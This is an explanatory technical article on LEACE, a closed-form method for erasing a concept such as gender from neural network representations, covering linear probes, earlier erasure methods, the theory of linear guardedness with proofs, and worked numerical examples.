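# LEACE: erasing a concept from neural representations with the smallest least-squares change

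## The problem of removing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure means editing the vectors inside a neural network so that a chosen piece of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes, can no longer be read from them. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is a 2023 method that does this with a formula, without further training of the network. It belongs to a family of linear methods that researchers have developed for language models and word vectors since about 2016. The earlier methods left open when the information is fully gone and how small a change is enough to remove it. LEACE resolves both questions, but only for linear classifiers.

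### Representations and probes

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer. At each layer, it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each input or each word of the input. This vector, which can be pictured as a point in $d$-dimensional space, is the *representation*, written $X$. In the standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is often studied in this research, $d$ is 768. The network learns to compute these numbers during training, without anyone assigning them meanings, and information about grammar, topic or gender is usually spread over many of them.

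To find out what a representation holds, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the representation as input and predicts a *concept label* $Z$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and reported that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. With language models, researchers usually train one probe after each layer on labeled examples, as *LPASS* (2025) describes.

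A linear probe computes $b + Wx$. For each class, it takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ and adds a constant, then predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, this divides the space with a flat surface. This is a crude way to read a vector, but it matters in practice because, as *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out, the last layer of a classification network is also a linear function of the representation below it. If no linear function can detect gender from that representation, the last layer can't either.

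### Why anyone would remove a concept

The fairness motive is easiest to see in hiring. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. The gaps correlated with the existing gender balance of the occupations, so such a classifier could make an imbalance worse.

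An obvious remedy is to delete first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text beforehand. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this, the gaps shrank and overall accuracy held up. But for a simple classifier based on which words occur, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women only fell from 0.85 to 0.74, because many other words correlate with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestral audition, where the jury can still hear the candidates' shoes. Editing the vectors is attractive because each vector already combines the information from explicit gender words and from the other words that correlate with gender.

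The other motive is scientific. A probe that recovers part of speech from BERT's vectors shows that the information is there, but not whether BERT uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing this by erasing the concept, running the rest of the network on the edited vectors, and checking whether its predictions get worse. The results did not match what the probes suggested. A linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. That accuracy is high because the word itself was visible in the input. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it to 62%.

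A drop like that means little on its own, since almost any damage to a network makes it worse. So as a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of directions chosen at random. For coarse part of speech, this lowered accuracy by fewer than five points, which makes the fall to 62% rather convincing. The result is less clear for a finer set of 45 tags. Erasing those tags removed 585 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%, but deleting 585 random directions was enough to cut it to 56%. When an eraser removes more than it needs to, it is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from losing the concept.

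### The tools, in a picture of four points

Suppose a network represents each of four biographies with two numbers. The first number is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 2 for doctors and −2 for lawyers. The two biographies of women are at $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and the two biographies of men are at $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$.

The *mean* is the average point, here $(0, 0)$. A *class mean* is the average over the examples that share one value of the concept label: $(1, 0)$ for the women and $(-1, 0)$ for the men. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when no straight-line trend connects them. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which is 1 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. Putting all of these in a table gives the covariance matrix

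$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix},$$

with zeros off the diagonal because gender and profession are unrelated among these four people.

Let the concept label $Z$ be $1$ for women and $-1$ for men. The covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and the label form the *cross-covariance* $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Here it is the column $(1, 0)$, because only the first coordinate covaries with gender. When the label has several classes, $Z$ is a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ has one column per class.

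A *projection* flattens the space onto a line, a plane or some higher-dimensional equivalent, and leaves alone whatever already lies there. Applying it twice therefore does the same as applying it once, or $P^2 = P$. The matrix

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero make up its *null space*, which for this $P$ is the horizontal axis. This projection is *orthogonal*, because it moves points at right angles to the line on which they land. An oblique projection moves them at a slant.

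*Whitening* rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction in which they vary. Halving the second coordinate does it here, and the tall rectangle of points becomes a square. In general one takes the square root of $\Sigma_{XX}$ (here the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2) and inverts it. The catch is that the inverse may not exist. If every vector carried a third coordinate that always equalled 5, its variance would be 0 and inverting would mean dividing by zero. The *pseudoinverse*, marked with a superscript plus, inverts a matrix in the directions where that is possible and puts zero in the others. So the whitening matrix is $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^+$, and it exists for any data with finite variance. (The letter $W$ also stands for a probe's weights; the context tells them apart.)

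### What an eraser has to do

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues set two requirements for removing a concept from a representation. After the edit, no linear classifier should predict the concept label more accurately than a rule based only on how common each label is. The edited vectors should also stay as useful as possible for their intended task.

Erasing a concept is trivial if the representation doesn't have to stay useful, because we can map every vector to zero. A linear probe then computes $b + W \cdot 0 = b$ whatever its weights are, so it gives every input the same scores. A nonlinear probe does too, since it always receives the same vector. But in the four-point example, this also erases the difference between doctors and lawyers. The projection $P$ removes gender just as thoroughly, since the women and the men both land on $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, but it keeps the professions distinct.

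LEACE compares the damage done by such edits using the *mean squared change*, the expected squared distance between a vector and its edited version. Under $P$ every point moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared change is 1. Under the all-zero edit it is $1 + 4 = 5$. Leaving the vectors unchanged gives 0 but doesn't remove gender. Distance is an imperfect proxy for usefulness, because a network may depend heavily on a direction in which its vectors hardly vary.

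In real data no single coordinate is "gender", the groups overlap, and someone has to work out which directions to remove.

### Linear erasers before LEACE

Early methods removed a direction that people chose by hand. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction for word vectors from pairs such as *he* and *she* and projected it out. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that the resulting vectors still contained information about gender. One alternative was to train the network against an adversary that tries to recover the concept, but this changes the model under study, and new classifiers could often still recover the concept afterwards.

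Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled data and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the vectors onto the null space of the classifier's weights, and repeats with a fresh classifier until the classifiers do no better than guessing. On GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced linear gender classification from 100% accuracy to 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. When INLP stops depends on the particular classifiers trained, and there is no formula for the final result and no guarantee that the edit is small. Each round also removes at least one dimension. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that the vectors shrink with every projection and eventually reach zero, the same result as the trivial eraser.

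Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the loop with a single optimisation problem. Leaving out some detail, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P} \; \sum_n \ell\big(z_n, \theta^\top P x_n\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. One side chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear predictor to make the loss small; the other chooses an orthogonal projection $P$, which removes $k$ dimensions, to make it large. For linear regression they solved this exactly: project out the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP's first direction is in general a different one, so INLP can remove more dimensions than it needs to. For classification they found no exact solution. Their method for that case, RLACE, alternates gradient steps on a relaxed version of the problem, and the user has to set $k$.

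Three other methods use means and covariances, without repeated training. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduce spectral attribute removal (SAL), which splits the cross-covariance matrix into orthogonal directions, orders them by how strongly each varies with the label, and projects out the top few. A threshold determines how many directions to remove. Their evidence for erasure is experimental. On GloVe embeddings, a linear gender classifier still had perfect accuracy after they removed one direction, but fell to 50.2% after they removed two.

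Mean Projection, from Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, is simpler still. With two classes it projects out the difference between the class means, and on the GloVe gender task this one projection did the work of 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. Their explanation is that the classifier inside INLP places its dividing surface mainly by the points at the edges of each group, whereas a mean takes in all the points. The price is sensitivity to outliers. A few extreme points can drag a mean away from the bulk of its group, and the projection may then leave the groups fairly easy to tell apart. (They were counting misclassified points. The guarantee in LEACE is about the losses that classifiers minimise in training, and the two can come apart.)

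Fair PCA also makes the class means coincide. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of fair PCA with an exact solution, but as part of principal component analysis, which compresses data to $k$ dimensions with the least squared error. With two groups, $k$ can be at most $d - 1$, and at that value fair PCA discards the same direction as Mean Projection. At any smaller $k$, it discards more than erasure requires.

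*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) formally defined what it means for a dataset to be guarded against linear classifiers, and described common erasure methods as approximating this condition. With the right settings, SAL, Mean Projection and Fair PCA can meet it exactly, but nobody had yet proved this. None of the three makes the smallest possible change to the representation.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel, Cotterell, Raff and Biderman (2023) showed how to compute an affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that erases a concept, directly from the means and covariances of labelled data. They proved that after the edit no linear predictor of the concept beats the best constant guess, and that no other affine edit with this property has a smaller mean squared change. LEACE superseded two earlier methods, INLP and RLACE, whose development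 Ravfogel had led. In BERT, LEACE erased part of speech by removing 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of it readable. The paper was presented at NeurIPS 2023, and the code was released through EleutherAI, the research group to which Belrose and Biderman belonged.

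## What linear guardedness means and when it holds

The guarantee that no linear predictor of the concept beats the best constant guess depends on which predictors are allowed and how guesses are scored. *LEACE* starts from a definition that leaves both open, then specifies them.

### Predictors, losses and the best constant guess

Suppose the concept label $Z$ has $k$ classes, each with a nonzero probability. A predictor $\eta$ takes a representation and returns $k$ real-valued scores, one per class. A loss $\mathcal{L}(\eta(x), z)$ compares those scores with the correct class $z$ and returns a penalty of zero or more. The most common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which logistic regression uses. It turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

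$$\mathcal{L}(\eta, z) = -\log \frac{e^{\eta_z}}{\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\eta_i}}.$$

Training a probe means searching some class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors for the one with the lowest expected loss. A representation $X$ *guards* the label relative to $\mathcal{V}$ and a set of losses if, for every loss in the set, it makes this lowest expected loss as high as any representation could:

$$X \in \underset{X'}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X'), Z)\big].$$

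Here $X'$ ranges over all random vectors of $d$ numbers with a finite mean, and "inf" is the lowest value that the predictors can reach or approach. A guarded representation is therefore among the worst possible inputs for predicting $Z$ with these predictors.

Comparing $X$ with every conceivable representation is unwieldy, so *LEACE* introduces a benchmark that involves no representation at all. The *trivially attainable loss* is the lowest expected loss of a predictor that gives the same scores $b$ to every input:

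$$L_\tau = \inf_{b \in \mathbb{R}^k} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)\big].$$

For cross-entropy, the best constant scores are the logarithms of the class frequencies, $b_j = \log \mathbb{P}(Z=j)$. If half of the biographies in a dataset describe women, $L_\tau$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If three quarters do, it falls to 0.562, because guessing is easier when one answer is more common.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all the constant predictors, a representation guards the label exactly when no predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves a loss below $L_\tau$. Every predictor gives constant scores on the all-zero representation, so the lowest loss there is $L_\tau$. If $X$ guards the label, the label is at least as hard to predict from $X$ as from the all-zero representation, so the lowest loss on $X$ is at least $L_\tau$. It is also at most $L_\tau$, because the constant predictors are available. Conversely,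 if the lowest loss on $X$ is $L_\tau$, no other representation can have a higher lowest loss, because the constant predictors are available there too, so $X$ guards the label. The argument doesn't depend on linearity or convexity, so it also holds when $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of neural networks.

The special case relevant to LEACE is *linear guardedness*, where the predictors are linear, $\eta(x) = b + Wx$, and the losses are all nonnegative losses that are convex in the scores. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex. The share of wrong answers is not, because the error on each example jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses a cut-off.

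### The earlier definition, through usable information

The earlier definition of guardedness, from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, uses $\mathcal{V}$-information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced $\mathcal{V}$-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* because the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, does not depend on how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message can have as much mutual information with a label as the plain text does, even though a reader without the key cannot use it.

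$\mathcal{V}$-information measures only the information that a given family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ be the lowest expected cross-entropy the family can achieve when predicting $Z$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ the lowest it can achieve without any input. The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Z$, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ for short, is the amount by which $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ falls below $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$.

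If the family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor may always ignore its input, a condition they call optional ignorance. Without it, extra information could make the family's best prediction worse, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ could be negative. *LEACE* prevents this by requiring that $\mathcal{V}$ contain all constant functions.

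*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defines a representation as $\varepsilon$-guarded if its $\mathcal{V}$-information about the concept is below $\varepsilon$. With cross-entropy, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the trivially attainable loss. If no predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve a lower loss using the representation, then the representation has zero $\mathcal{V}$-information and is $\varepsilon$-guarded for every positive $\varepsilon$. The newer definition requires the information to be zero, not just small, and also covers the other convex losses.

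Even a small amount of remaining information can matter, because a classifier can be right every time with a loss barely below that of a constant guess. In an example from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, a classifier gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of only $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, its loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess. This example concerns a single classifier, not the best in its family. A logistic regression with no limit on its weights could scale them up until such a consistent lead became near certainty, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information would then be large. The problem is more serious for families whose weights are limited, so the same paper gives a separate definition based on accuracy, comparing the best accuracy with and without the representation.

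### Five equivalent conditions

For a one-hot label, *LEACE* proves that the following statements are either all true or all false:

- $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
- Every class mean equals the overall mean: $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for each class $j$.
- The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.
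- Every linear predictor gives each class the same average scores.

The list is useful because nobody can train every linear predictor with every convex loss, but anyone can compare class means after a single pass through the data. With INLP, one could only confirm that the latest classifier had failed. For gender and a BERT vector, the check is whether the two class means are equal in all 768 dimensions.

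Guardedness is equivalent to a constant predictor being optimal, by the argument with the zero vector. The rest of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, one derivative and a line of algebra.

### Equal means imply guardedness

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. For example, squaring is convex, and the squares of 0 and 2 average 2, which is more than 1, the square of their average.

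Now assume that the class means are equal, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss. Group the expected loss by class:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + WX, Z)\big]
&= \sum_j \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+WX, j) \mid Z=j\big] \\
&\ge \sum_j \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[b+WX \mid Z=j],\, j\big) && \text{(convexity)} \\
&= \sum_j \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\, \mathcal{L}\big(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j],\, j\big) && \text{(linearity)} \\
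&= \sum_j \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\, \mathcal{L}\big(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, j\big) && \text{(equal means)} \\
&\ge L_\tau.
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality marked "convexity" is Jensen's, applied within each class. Replacing the individual examples' scores with their class average cannot increase the loss. Because the predictor is linear, this average is the score at the class mean, so the predictor does no better than it would if every example sat at its class mean. When the class means coincide, they all equal $\mathbb{E}[X]$, so the scores there are the constant vector $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, and by definition no constant predictor has a loss below $L_\tau$.

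Either assumption can fail in practice. A nonlinear probe's average score is generally not its score at the average point, so equal class means do not constrain its average score. A loss that isn't convex, such as the share of wrong answers after a cut-off, may go up when the scores are averaged. But the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so the classes may differ in spread, have long tails or fall into several clusters.

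### Guardedness implies equal means

Conversely, suppose the best constant predictor is optimal for every convex loss. Then it is optimal for cross-entropy, and that alone implies that the class means are equal.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the predictor gives to class $i$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score $\eta_i$ is $p_i - Z_i$, the predicted probability minus the truth. Since $\eta_i = b_i + W_i X$, where $W_i$ is the $i$-th row of the weights, the derivative with respect to $W_i$ is $(p_i - Z_i)X$. The best constant predictor has $W = 0$, and it gives class $i$ the probability $\mathbb{P}(Z=i)$ on every input. If no linear predictor does better, the expected derivative at this point must be zero:

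$$
\begin{aligned}
0 &= \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{P}(Z=i) - Z_i)\,X\big] \\
&= \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\,\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] \\
&= \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because $Z_i$ is 1 for members of class $i$ and 0 for everyone else. Each class has a nonzero probability, so dividing by it gives $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$. (Taking the derivative inside the expectation is legitimate because $p_i - Z_i$ always lies between −1 and 1, and $X$ has a finite mean.)

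If the mean of some class differs from the overall mean, moving $W_i$ slightly toward that class mean lowers the loss, so the representation is not guarded. The more general proof in *LEACE* covers any loss with bounded derivatives in which the derivative for an incorrect class is never zero and does not depend on which other class is correct.

Checking logistic regression is therefore enough to cover every other convex loss. If its best solution on some distribution is constant, then the class means are equal, and by Jensen's inequality no linear predictor can beat the best constant one under any other convex loss.

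Some losses do not qualify, including the hinge loss used by support vector machines. It is zero when the correct answer leads by at least a fixed margin, and it increases linearly as the lead falls below that margin. Suppose 90% of biographies describe women, and one coordinate is 1 for half the biographies and −1 for the other half. Women make up 95% of the people at 1 and 85% of those at −1. Because women are the majority at both values, the support vector machine's best solution gives the same score everywhere. Yet the coordinate's mean is about 0.06 for women and −0.5 for men. Logistic regression would detect this difference because it fits the class probabilities, not just the majority answer.

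### Covariances and average scores

The covariance condition is a restatement of equal means. Take coordinate $i$ of the representation and class $j$. Because $Z_j$ is either 0 or 1, its mean is $\mathbb{P}(Z=j)$, and the expected product of $X_i$ and $Z_j$ is $\mathbb{P}(Z=j)\,\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j]$. The covariance is the expected product minus the product of the two means. Taking out the common factor $\mathbb{P}(Z=j)$ gives

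$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

If every class has nonzero probability, the covariance on the left side is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean in that coordinate. Apart from its sign, this covariance with the label is the derivative of the loss at the constant predictor, which appeared in the cross-entropy proof.

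The factor $\mathbb{P}(Z=j)$ makes a small covariance hard to interpret. If a class makes up 1% of the data and its mean is one unit away from the overall mean, the covariance is only 0.01. The equivalence holds only for exact zeros, so a rare class's mean may be far from the overall mean even when the covariance is close to zero.

The identity also limits how many directions the label can be linearly tied to. The entries of a one-hot label always add up to 1, so the $k$ columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ add up to zero, and at most $k-1$ of them are linearly independent. This is why LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT when the label was one of 18 parts of speech.

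Later work tends to start from the covariance condition, since it is easy to impose on an edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), for example, requires zero covariance between the edited vectors and the label. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), which steers generative models by editing their internal vectors, uses the same constraint. For one-hot labels, the equivalence holds for all convex losses at once, though *MidSteer* presents it as a result about squared loss.

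The remaining condition is that every linear predictor has the same average score on each class. If the class means are equal, then $\mathbb{E}[b+WX \mid Z=j] = b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every class, so the average scores are equal too. Conversely, if the condition holds, it holds for the predictor whose score is the coordinate $X_i$, so the class means agree in coordinate $i$. This is true for every $i$, so the class means are equal.

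This covers predictors trained for a different purpose. If a linear classifier predicts professions from vectors that guard gender, women and men have the same average score for "nurse". *LEACE* calls this statistical parity. However, the term usually refers to decisions, and equal average scores don't guarantee that equal shares of women and men score above a cut-off.

### A worked example with eight biographies

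In the earlier example with four biographies, moving the women's mean onto the men's would make the two groups coincide point for point. Linear guardedness requires far less, so a case in which the groups overlap without matching illustrates it better.

Suppose a network represents each of eight biographies by a single number. Three of the four women have the value 1 and one has −1, while three of the four men have −1 and one has 1. The mean is 0.5 for the women and −0.5 for the men, so subtracting 1 from every woman's value makes the means equal.

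| | Values before | Mean before | Values after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −0.5 |
| Men | −1, −1, −1, 1 | −0.5 | −1, −1, −1, 1 | −0.5 |

With two classes, logistic regression needs only one score, $s = b + wx$, because only the difference between the two classes' scores matters. It gives "woman" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Before the shift, three of the four people at $x=1$ are women, and one of the four at $x=-1$. The best fit matches these shares, with $b = 0$ and $w = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. Its loss is 0.562, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess. The difference, 0.131, is the $\mathcal{V}$-information that $x$ carries about gender for this family of predictors.

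After the shift, look at the constant predictor $b = w = 0$, which gives everyone a probability of one half. Code women as $z = 1$ and men as $z = 0$. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_n \big(\tfrac{1}{2} - z_n\big)x_n = \frac{1}{8}\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-2)\Big) = 0,$$

because the women's values and the men's values both add up to −2. The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero as well, since there are four of each. Cross-entropy is convex in $b$ and $w$, so a point where both derivatives vanish is a global minimum. The best logistic regression is now constant, and its loss is 0.693.

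Any nonzero slope raises the loss. With the most favourable $b$, the loss is 0.781 for both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. At $w = 1$, six of the eight people have a slightly lower loss than under the constant predictor, but the woman at −2 and the man at 1 have much higher ones, which more than offset the reductions. A cut-off at −0.5 would still sort those six people correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses.

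The distinction matters when people audit an edited representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for AUROC, a measure of ranking. For the label in the example, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. A logistic probe fitted to its optimum on guarded data gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5. That result is not evidence about new data, and it doesn't mean that every linear score is uninformative as a ranking. In the example, ranking people by the shifted number puts the woman ahead in 9 of the 16 woman–man pairs, an AUROC of 0.56.

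A practical drawback of the shift is that it requires knowing which vectors represent women. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that if an affine edit may change only one of two groups, the least-squares optimal way to guard the label is to move that group by the difference of the means. LEACE has to apply the same formula to every vector without using its label.

### When the label is a number

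Some concepts, such as age, have no classes. *LEACE* extends the theory to labels that take arbitrary numerical values, but only for the squared loss $\lVert \eta - z \rVert^2$ of ordinary least-squares regression.

For squared loss, the derivative argument is almost the same. The best constant prediction is $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, and at $W = 0$ the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $W$ is $-2\operatorname{Cov}(Z, X)$. Because squared loss is convex, the constant predictor is optimal exactly when the covariance is zero. Xu and colleagues express the same result in terms of information. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the $\mathcal{V}$-information equals the label's total variance times $R^2$, the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. When the covariance is zero, $R^2$ is zero, and so is the $\mathcal{V}$-information.

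The proof for all convex losses does not extend to numerical labels because it needs the mean of $X$ to be the same at every value of the label. Zero covariance guarantees this for a one-hot label, but for a numerical label it only rules out a linear trend in those means. For example, let $Z$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $X = Z^2$. The covariance is zero because the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel, so a least-squares regression of $Z$ on $X$ is flat. But $X$ still determines whether $Z$ is 0.

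A linear predictor can exploit this under another convex loss. Suppose we estimate the label's 90th percentile, with a loss of 0.9 per unit for guessing too low and 0.1 per unit for guessing too high. The best constant guess is 1, with an expected loss of 0.1. The linear predictor $\eta(x) = x$ reduces the expected loss to 0.067. If the three values were coded as classes, the dependence would show in the class means of $X$, which are 1, 0 and 1. So erasing age brackets can be a stricter task than erasing age in years.

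Some descriptions of the result therefore overstate it. According to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), no linear classifier or regressor can recover a continuous target that has zero covariance with the representation. This is right for least-squares regression. But in the three-value example, a linear classifier that predicts whether the label is positive beats a constant guess, since half of the cases with $X=1$ are positive and none of those with $X=0$ are.

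If the representation and the label are jointly Gaussian, linear guardedness implies full independence, because zero covariance does, so even nonlinear predictors gain nothing. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) analyses erasure for regression targets in a model of this kind, using a procedure that repeatedly fits least squares and stops once the cross-covariance is zero. Whether a real network's vectors are close enough to Gaussian for this to help is an empirical question.

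## Deriving the smallest affine edit

For a one-hot label, zero cross-covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness. Whether an affine edit $r(x) = Px + b$ erases the concept therefore depends only on whether the $d \times d$ matrix $P$ satisfies a condition that takes one line of algebra to derive.

### Which edits erase the concept

Adding a constant to a random vector doesn't change its covariance with anything, and multiplying the vector by a matrix multiplies the covariance by the same matrix:

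$$\operatorname{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

The edit therefore erases the concept exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Each column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a multiple of the difference between one class mean and the overall mean, so the null space of $P$ must contain all of these differences. The constant $b$ does not affect this condition. If the label is numerical, the condition gives guardedness only for squared loss.

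Many matrices satisfy the condition, which requires each row of $P$ to be perpendicular to every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. If $\ell$ is the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, the $d$ entries in each row must satisfy $\ell$ independent equations. This leaves $d - \ell$ free entries per row and $d(d-\ell)$ in the whole matrix. For gender and BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, $\ell = 1$, so 589,056 of the 589,824 entries remain free, plus another 768 in $b$. *LEACE* points out that the valid matrices form a linear subspace, so any weighted sum of two valid matrices is also valid. The subspace contains the all-zero matrix, Mean Projection, full-rank SAL and many matrices that are not projections.

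No invertible matrix qualifies, because an invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero. Shrinking the vectors' component along the concept's direction to 1% of its length is not enough, since a probe can multiply its weight on that direction by 100. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between two data sources relative to the spread of the edited data. On this measure, an invertible edit removes nothing, however strongly it shrinks the vectors.

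The condition also doesn't depend on how strong the covariance is. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, give an extreme example in which the representation and the concept are both vectors of four numbers, and the concept stands for everything in a clinician's summary of a case. Two of the covariances are only 0.003 and 0.006, but the four columns are linearly independent, so $\ell = d$ and the only valid matrix is $P = 0$. For audits meant to keep weakly related information, they propose removing only the directions whose correlation with the summary reaches a threshold, so the erasure is no longer exact.

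When the concept label is one-hot with few classes, the erasure condition leaves much of the edit undetermined, and LEACE uses this freedom to make the edit small. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* uses some of it to also require $P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$, which preserves the covariance between the representation and a task label $Y$.

### The minimisation problem on four points

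The problem that LEACE solves is

$$\min_{P,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX + b - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

*LEACE* includes an example small enough to solve by hand. Let $X_1$ and the label $Z$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. The representation $(X_1, X_2)$ then takes four equally likely values, and

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

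The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ makes the second column of $P$ zero, so each edited coordinate has to be a multiple of $X_1$. (All the means are zero, so $b$ can be zero as well.) The best multiple for the first coordinate is $X_1$ itself, with no error. For the second coordinate, the expected squared error of using $aX_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(aX_1 - X_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big((a-1)X_1 - Z\big)^2 = (a-1)^2 + 1,$$

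which is smallest at $a = 1$. The optimal matrix therefore has two identical rows:

$$P^* = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The orthogonal projection that removes the same direction sets the second coordinate to zero, which amounts to choosing $a = 0$.

| $Z$ | Original point | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
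| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 4 |
| Mean | | | 1 | | 2 |

Both edits make the two classes coincide point for point. The orthogonal projection does more damage because it discards all of $X_2$, including the part that came from $X_1$ and is unrelated to the label. LEACE restores that part by using $X_1$ to estimate $X_2$.

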